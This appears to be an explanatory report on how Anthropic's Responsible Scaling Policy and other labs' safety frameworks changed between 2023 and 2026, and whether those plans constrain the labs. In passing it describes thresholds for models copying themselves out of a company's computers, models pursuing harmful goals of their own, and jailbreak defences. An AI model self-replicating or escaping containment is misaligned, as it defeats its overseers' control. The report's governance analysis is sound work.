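# Do AI labs keep to their published safety plans when circumstances change?

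## What do AI labs promise in their safety plans, and what would count as being bound by them?

AI safety plans are public documents in which the companies that build the most advanced AI models say how they intend to keep those models from causing serious harm, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or speeding up AI research until people can no longer control it. These companies, usually called labs, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They began publishing the plans in 2023, mostly before any law required it. Scholars have long asked whether treaties change what the countries that sign them do. The same question applies to safety plans, because each lab writes its own and can rewrite it.

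### The kinds of plan

A safety framework is a lab's policy on which safeguards a model needs, depending on its abilities. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It grades models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the capacity to act on their own. OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

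A resource pledge is a promise of computing power, staff or money. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

A research agenda is a programme of safety research, which may include dates and targets. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes both. In February 2026 the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. The method had to match the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

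Labs have also made joint pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, and to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new release. Other commitments are softer, such as to "work toward" sharing information about risks and to "prioritize" research on harms to society. The companies intended the commitments to hold until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

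Under the scope clause, commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. If "current" refers to the time of each release, those commitments don't cover a model slightly weaker than a rival's best. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023*, for a second group of companies, instead measured models against the signatory's own most advanced model, so a company could not avoid the commitments merely by trailing the leaders.

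The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 go further. The UK government announced sixteen signatories, including companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. The framework would name the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company had chosen them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But a company may proceed if it judges for itself that the remaining risk is low enough, and its approach "may evolve" so long as it publishes the change and the reasons. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by March 2025.

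### Where the if-then commitment came from

These frameworks center on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the lab will do Y before going further. The form took shape in autumn 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been advising on the idea. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it described the policy's most notable part as a commitment to pause scaling or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models.

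A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued for such policies on the grounds that people who feared catastrophe soon and people who thought the worry premature could both accept a rule that stops development only when tests find danger. METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not mean them to replace regulation. In October, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, called on major companies to promptly lay out detailed "if-then" commitments, under independent scrutiny, to bridge the time until regulation was complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of company frameworks.

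### One commitment in five pieces

Suppose a lab publishes the following promise, which is invented.

> If our laboratory trials show that a model can guide a person with basic biology training through making a pandemic virus, we will not release it until outside experts have tried and failed to get such help from it, and until its weights are safe from theft by criminals. Our safety officer decides whether these conditions hold. The board may amend this policy and will publish each amendment.

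The promise resembles the worked example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea. It consists of a threshold, a test that detects it, a required action, a person who decides, and a way to change the text. METR's list of components groups the last two under "accountability", but they fail in different ways. A lab can escape the promise through any of the five parts without violating its wording, and may do so in good faith.

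The threshold depends on words such as "guide" and "basic". Karnofsky defines his version in footnotes, where the would-be attacker has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial" chance of success means more than about 10 percent. OpenAI's High threshold for such weapons depended on "meaningfully improved assistance", and OpenAI called its levels speculative. A lab that finds its model somewhat useful to novices can conclude that the help is not yet meaningful. But a precise threshold can also permit a dangerous model, because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, as one researcher said in an interview for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

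An ideal test would ask novices to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run such a test. Labs instead use stand-ins, which range from laboratory exercises with a harmless microbe to sets of questions about biology. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that the simple question tests were the most common. A model that fails easy questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a model that passes them may or may not be able to. A lab whose model passes every question test can therefore truthfully say that no trial has shown the dangerous ability. A lab that tests weakly can say the same, because some abilities appear only when a tester prompts the model more skilfully, trains it further or gives it tools. Karnofsky's partial remedy is a buffer, which requires safeguards once tests suggest that the model is near the threshold. The invented lab's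 promise begins "if our laboratory trials show", but nothing obliges the lab to run any trials, so it can avoid triggering the promise simply by running none.

A lab can also leave the required action vague or undefined. Google DeepMind's first framework listed safeguards without tying them to particular thresholds, Karnofsky noted, and if a model outpaced its safeguards, the company would pause "or implement additional protocols". According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Anthropic's policy referred until February 2026 to a tier of safeguards, ASL-4, that the company never clearly defined. In the invented promise, the lab could satisfy "tried and failed" by hiring two experts for an afternoon. The lab also promised only not to *release* the model, so it could still use it for its own research in the meantime. METR's 2023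 outline prevented this by counting internal use as deployment.

The safety officer who decides whether a threshold has been reached works for the lab and knows the consequences of saying yes. Anthropic gave this conflict of interest as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. According to Williams and Freund, it argued that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They found that the replacement policy still leaves most of the judging to Anthropic, which "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact". Karnofsky thought the long-run success of such commitments would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation.

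Under Anthropic's 2024 rule for amending its policy, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure slows changes down, but the company that the policy restrains still controls amendments to it. A lab can also write an exception in advance, in the form of a competitor clause, which makes its safeguards depend on what other developers do. METR suggested one in 2023, but said a lab that invoked it should tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's one-sentence sample from a year later lets a lab stop adhering to its plan when a less careful developer is close to building more capable models. The sample leaves out the requirement to disclose, though Karnofsky points readers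 to fuller wording from METR.

### When a plan constrains

A safety plan constrains a lab when the lab gives up more for safety than it would have without the plan, for example by delaying a release or moving engineers from products to security. The size of the constraint is the difference between what the lab gave up with the plan in force and what the same lab would have given up had it never published one. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the first amount, but nobody can observe the second.

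Karnofsky quotes a statement by Anthropic that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3, the tier of safeguards that its policy would require next. This hiring was a cost, and Anthropic attributed it to the policy. But any firm whose main asset is its model weights has reason to protect them from theft, so some unknown share of those hires belongs in *c*₀.

Scholars of treaties know this problem. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) took issue with colleagues who had found that states mostly keep their agreements, with little enforcement. They gave the example of a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States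 likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they sign treaties requiring what they were going to do anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each can punish the other's cheating by suspending cooperation. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A lab that writes its own promises and faces no penalty for dropping them has even less reason to keep them, so this logic suggests its promises will either be shallow or give way when they become hard to keep.

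Statistical studies disagree about how much treaties change what states do. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied the article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which states give up restrictions on certain payments. She concluded that signing did little to constrain states once she accounted for the conditions that led them to sign. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins disputed her statistical method and argued that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and keep them complying afterwards. A dozen or so labs and three years of history will not yield a clean estimate of how much safety plans constrain labs, since scholars could not agree about treaties even with many countries to compare.

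The remaining evidence comes from particular cases, and consists of what a lab gave up, when, and the reason it gave at the time. The most informative cases are those where following the plan conflicted with the lab's evident commercial interest. A change to the plan's wording shortly before a model would have crossed a threshold is also informative, because a lab has little reason to remove a rule that it doesn't expect to limit what it does.

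For a promise whose condition has never been met, even *c*₁ is close to zero. Karnofsky saw this as one of the attractions of if-then commitments, because people who doubted that dangerous abilities would arrive could accept one, expecting it to "amount to little beyond running evaluations". In 2024 he judged that the best models probably still fell short of the threshold in his example. If a lab breaks no promises before the condition is met, that gives little idea of how it will act when it has a finished model and a rival is a month ahead.

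### Six outcomes, and why a revision is not a breach

A promise in a safety plan can meet with six outcomes:

- *Upheld*: the condition came about, or the date arrived, and the lab did what it had promised.
- *Tightened*: the lab changed the text to demand more of itself.
- *Loosened openly*: the lab changed the text to demand less, and announced the change or listed it in its change log.
- *Silently revised*: the lab changed the text and did neither.
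- *Missed*: the condition came about, or the date arrived, while the promise still stood, and the lab did not keep it.
- *Never tested*: the condition has not come about.

Several of these can apply to the same promise. If a lab raises a threshold in March and complies with the higher one in April, it has openly loosened its promise and then upheld it. Counting only the April result would make the lab's record look better than it is. A lab can also uphold a promise without being constrained by it. Anthropic met its jailbreak-finding goal three months early, but it might have built the same system without a roadmap.

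This report classifies revised commitments separately from "missed" ones because the labs reserved the right to revise. OpenAI introduced its framework in 2023 as "a living document", and in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had always intended its own policy to be one too. There is a good case for allowing revision, because keeping a bad test would not protect anyone. Karnofsky described the early commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

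The labs promised to revise their plans openly. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons for any changes. Anthropic has promised to log every change on its website and in the policy document, and it posts recent versions, up to version 3.4 (July 2026), with a marked-up comparison to the previous text. If a lab that has made such a promise changes its plan without saying so, it breaks the promise even if the new wording is stricter.

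Cases in which a lab described its policy in firmer terms than the fine print supported are harder to judge. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund approve of the 2026 rewrite on balance, but they think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise to pause and failed to correct it. An employee or legislator who had relied on the summary lost an assurance when the text changed, even if Anthropic broke no clause.

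## How did Anthropic's promise to pause change between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Under the first, the company had to stop training if its safeguards were not ready for the model it was building. Under the ninth, version 3.4, it must delay only under conditions that depend on its competitors. Most of this change came in a February 2026 rewrite, but Anthropic had already dropped parts of the original promise.

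### Version 1.0 and its levels

In its first policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were and set safeguards for each level. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and it required stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. Williams and Freund describe the central rule as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

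The way the levels worked implied a duty to pause training. Suppose engineers were about to train an ASL-3 model and the security team needed another six months. The company would have had to delay training until the security team was done, because thieves could steal the model even if the company didn't release it.

The levels above ASL-3 were nearly blank. Anthropic later said this was deliberate, because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It promised to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would need tests for ASL-4 by the time it was building ASL-3 models. The order matters because a company that writes a test before it has the model doesn't yet know whether a strict test would keep it from releasing a product.

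### Version 2.0 and the company's review of itself

Anthropic replaced the text in October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said the update came from a year's practice and from lessons from risk management in other high-consequence industries. The policy's changelog describes the new text as more flexible but still containing the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

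The duty to pause survived in version 2.0, but fewer abilities triggered stricter safeguards, and the company had more say over how to judge them. Version 1.0 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. A model that reached it automatically needed stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not justify ASL-3.

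Anthropic also stopped setting its tests in advance and having the board approve them. Instead, it promised to present evidence that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This could be stricter than a fixed test, since a lack of evidence would now count against the company, but it also let the company choose its evidence after seeing the model.

Other changes narrowed the safeguards themselves:

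- Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with a description of the results they had to achieve.
- It dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers.
- For internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers, it accepted access controls and monitoring in place of the intensive red-teaming that a general release required.
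- The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that the old policy had aimed at "containment", which covers a model copying itself out of the company's computers as well as a thief taking it. The new one dealt only with security.

In the other direction, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also began giving the people who decide on releases reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, with input from internal critics and outside experts.

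Alongside the new text, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the old one. It reported four shortfalls.

The latest round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to get better results out of the models. The new policy extended the interval to six months because the company had found that a three-month cycle led teams to test often when they should have been improving their tests.

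Anthropic had also replaced version 1.0's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with tasks it considered better. The policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change, an ambiguity that version 2.0 removed.

Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, which testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The omissions included asking the model to reason step by step and choosing the best of many answers. Anthropic thought the risk of greatly underestimating a model was low and said it was now tracking such gaps. At the same time, it dropped the policy's requirement that testers use 1 percent of a model's computing power for elicitation, and instead required them to match the effort a real adversary would make.

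The fourth shortfall concerned Version 1.0's requirement of a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models Anthropic tested and the threshold. Effective compute multiplies growth in computing power by improvements in efficiency. If a lab tests again at every fourfold increase, a model that passes with a sixfold buffer cannot cross the threshold before the next test. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish this buffer. It said it had relied on rough predictions because nobody knew how to make confident ones. The new text has no fixed buffer.

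None of the four cases looks dangerous in hindsight, and Anthropic judged that they all posed minimal risk. The review is more useful as evidence of how the company responded when its practice didn't match its rules. In three of the four cases, it rewrote the rule. It also concluded that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies", which foreshadows the 2026 change.

### What became of the ASL-4 promise

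Anthropic withdrew the rolling promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. In the current policy's changelog, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise and argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. For example, a model might be able to automate AI research well before it could help a state design weapons, and then it would make little sense to ask whether it was an ASL-4 model. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

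Someone who followed only the policy page could have missed this change. In its note there, Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 "minor updates" and described the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced. As of May 2026, the page had a marked-up comparison for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1.

Less than two months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time. The models that needed them were presumably in development by March, so the ASL-4 tests were coming due when the company dropped its commitment to write them. Version 2.1 did include part of what Anthropic had promised. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and it split the threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically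 accelerating progress. But it did not specify the matching safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels were still "largely undefined". For almost two and a half years, the company had promised to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, without specifying what those safeguards were above ASL-3.

### Version 3.0, step by step

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Anthropic split the old promise into several parts, each of which requires less than the original or something different.

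In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic began separating what it would do from what it thought the whole industry should do. A table lists dangerous abilities and gives, for each one, the company's own plans and its recommendations for every developer. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plan for automated research is far from what it recommends for developers in general. It recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer make a strong argument that nobody can use the model to cause a catastrophe, either through the product or by stealing it. The argument has to cover teams backed by the most powerful states and company insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe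 by itself. Anthropic's own plan for the same situation is a list of tasks: complete some ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, assess whether its models behave as intended, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish what it finds. The company could finish every task and still be unable to make the argument. It acknowledges in the policy that "we cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

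The gap is much smaller for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promised to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expected to meet its own recommendation continuously.

The dated tasks went into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its goals are public targets, "not hard commitments", and Anthropic has promised to report openly on its progress. The company may change the goals, though it promised to "strive to avoid" weakening one simply because it could not meet it. Anthropic has since completed some goals, postponed one and retired another, according to its archive of former goals.

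Anthropic now bases its decisions about developing and releasing models on Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models, their dangerous abilities and the safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic published the first with version 3.0 of the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve it too.

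No finding in a Risk Report automatically stops a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the new policy in detail, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete. That seems right, since a company has less reason to leave out or play down problems in a report that cannot by itself block a release. But it means readers have to trust whatever other process decides whether to release the model.

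The last new element is external review. Anthropic must obtain it only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge the company's conclusions. The reviewer then gets an almost complete copy and 30 days to comment publicly. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. When either condition is not met, Anthropic promised only to "work toward" such reviews.

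### What the policy still requires on delay

Version 3.0 uses the word "delay" in an appendix about competitors, which describes three situations:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Then it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
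- *Every relevant competitor is careful.* Anthropic has strong evidence that all developers with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Then it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but "will not necessarily delay".

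None of this obliges Anthropic to wait if it is level with a rival that takes fewer precautions. Version 1.0 would have required it to stop in that situation if its own safeguards were not ready. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases as well. It described this as a clarification, and the sentence does not require it to pause.

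### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic said when it explained the rewrite that parts of the old policy had worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it had built better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and had done so at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

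Anthropic gave three reasons for changing course. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and stronger models become available before such trials end. Second, governments had acted more slowly on AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND describes its security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

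Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and chose to restructure "before we reach these higher levels".

The ambiguity of the thresholds is the weakest of these reasons for dropping a duty to pause. Since 2024 Anthropic had been required to show that a model was far from a threshold, so doubt was already a reason to add safeguards, and Anthropic says it did add them when in doubt. Ambiguity mainly made it harder to persuade governments and other companies that the danger had arrived, which was another aim of the policy. The third reason is stronger, but Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly that case, when a model's capabilities exceeded its safeguards. Its view had changed on whether pausing would help if other companies did not pause too. In version 3.0 Anthropic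 argued that if careful companies stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The timing suggests that the old promise was close to having a practical effect. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, but would not necessarily have stopped any work. Anthropic published a report along those lines anyway. The more demanding requirements belonged to higher levels, whose details the company had never specified.

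The change was not sudden either. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer helped to popularise if-then commitments, led the work on the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". He denied that a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted it, saying his loss of hope was "not a very recent update". His account suggests that the internal debate began by early 2025, yet version 2.2 of the policy, issued that May, still opened with the old commitment.

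Mowshowitz, who posts as thezvi, wrote that Anthropic "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions" when it moved to version 3.0 of its safety policy. He expected the new policy to have some influence on the company, but said the policy's fundamental design principle was flexibility. Williams and Freund approve of the rewrite on balance. Their main criticism is that Anthropic let the old promise seem firmer than it was.

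The footnote about competitors in version 2.2 supports them, but Anthropic forgot or ignored it when explaining the rewrite. The company wrote in version 3.0 that the previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If Anthropic read its promise as unconditional, it was reasonable for outsiders to read it that way too.

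Anthropic loosened the promise openly, announcing the change and publishing its reasons. Its amendment rule, kept from 2024, allows such changes with board approval and requires the company to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The changelog entry for version 3.0 consists of a sentence calling it "a comprehensive rewrite" and a link to the explanation.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Two of the revisions concern the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold matters more than any other in the new policy because it also defines a "highly capable" model, and both the delay clauses and the required external review depend on it.

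In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to meet because doubling the amount of research work does not necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

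Version 3.4 also excludes cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which progress keeps accelerating, and a steady pace might stay steady. The argument is reasonable, but the exclusion makes the threshold harder to reach. A company whose AI accounts for half of its progress may also understand less about how that work is done, whether or not overall progress is speeding up.

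There are now two ways to cross the policy's threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

Version 3.3 made the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one way and harder in another. Before, a model had to "significantly help" a team such as a moderately resourced group with expert support, and the weapon had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. But the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and a model can help a great deal without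 being able to do that.

The clearest tightening came in version 3.2, which let the Long-Term Benefit Trust require an external review of any Risk Report, even when the policy would not otherwise call for one. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for the reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust. However, the review may stay private.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified |
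|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | First text | | |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Threshold for AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards | Self-replication no longer triggers ASL-3; longer gap between tests; no fixed sixfold buffer | "ASL" refers to safeguards, not models |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
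| 2.2 (May 2025) | | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Roadmap; regular Risk Reports; external review in some cases | No unilateral duty to pause | |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | | Anthropic must seek internal feedback on Risk Reports, but no longer promises separate reviewers | Doubling refers to the pace of progress; Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Trust can request external review, approves reviewers and gets regular briefings | | |
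| 3.3 (May 2026) | Weapons as damaging as COVID-19 count | Model must replace a scarce specialist, not just help | Terminology |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | AI research threshold excludes a steady pace; unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff; reports may be up to 30 days out of date | Several reviewers can share one review |

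Anthropic has been open about most of these revisions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section near the start on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

### The threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the declaration appeared in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

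The two statements can both be true, but together they show a gap in the policy. Anthropic can cross the threshold because of its overall pace, whereas the rule on external review applies when a particular model has crossed it. If no existing model has crossed it, a heavily redacted Risk Report might not need an outside reviewer unless the trust asks for one. The delay clause for a company in the lead is broader because it also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it still requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

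An outside review has already shown how much the exact threshold matters. METR examined the August report's section on automated research, although Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

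Anthropic had revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. The new exclusion for a steady pace doesn't seem to have decided the matter, because the disagreement was about how much progress had sped up. Readers cannot check this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

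The policy has not changed since July. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. The policy may change, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish proposals on how fast AI development should go. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused general releases of new advanced models on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented its latest measures as voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

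In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He was writing about the field as a whole, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Version 3.4 contains no such rule. The nearest thing is the sentence from April, in which the company says it would strongly consider a pause.

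## When Anthropic has held a model back, did its policy require it?

In two cases in 2025, Anthropic acted as it did because of its policy. In 2026 the company kept a model from the public for about two months, stopped some training for several weeks and postponed its next large training run. The policy does not appear to have required any of these three steps.

### The ten-day hold and the first ASL-3 model

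In February 2025 Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. According to Hvylya, a news site retelling a TIME investigation, a controlled trial had indicated that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the team that looks for such dangers spent hours reviewing the results and were still not sure that the model was safe.

Version 2.0 of the policy, then in force, required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the weapons threshold. If it couldn't, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, which the company did not start using until three months later. So Anthropic had to resolve that doubt before release, and ten days of checking is roughly what one would expect from such a rule. A company with no policy might have checked too, but perhaps not for as long.

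By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold, so as a precaution it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards. This is the clearest case of Anthropic doing what its policy required. The safeguards took engineering work, but they did not prevent the release. Anthropic had publicly described the ones it was building in October 2024: limits on who could use a less restricted model, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks quickly. To protect the weights, it planned to give staff only temporary access, with a colleague's approval, and to plant fake weights as bait for thieves.

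### The footnote on insiders

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly left out of scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 left out both "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". Anthropic therefore no longer had to guard against a skilled engineer who stole the weights on his own initiative, or against an unskilled employee whom a foreign government had blackmailed.

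That month Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Applied to the footnote, that general charge would mean that Anthropic weakened a requirement just before it had to meet it. "Quietly" is only partly fair here. Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog and on its policy page, with a marked-up comparison, but described it as "a minor revision".

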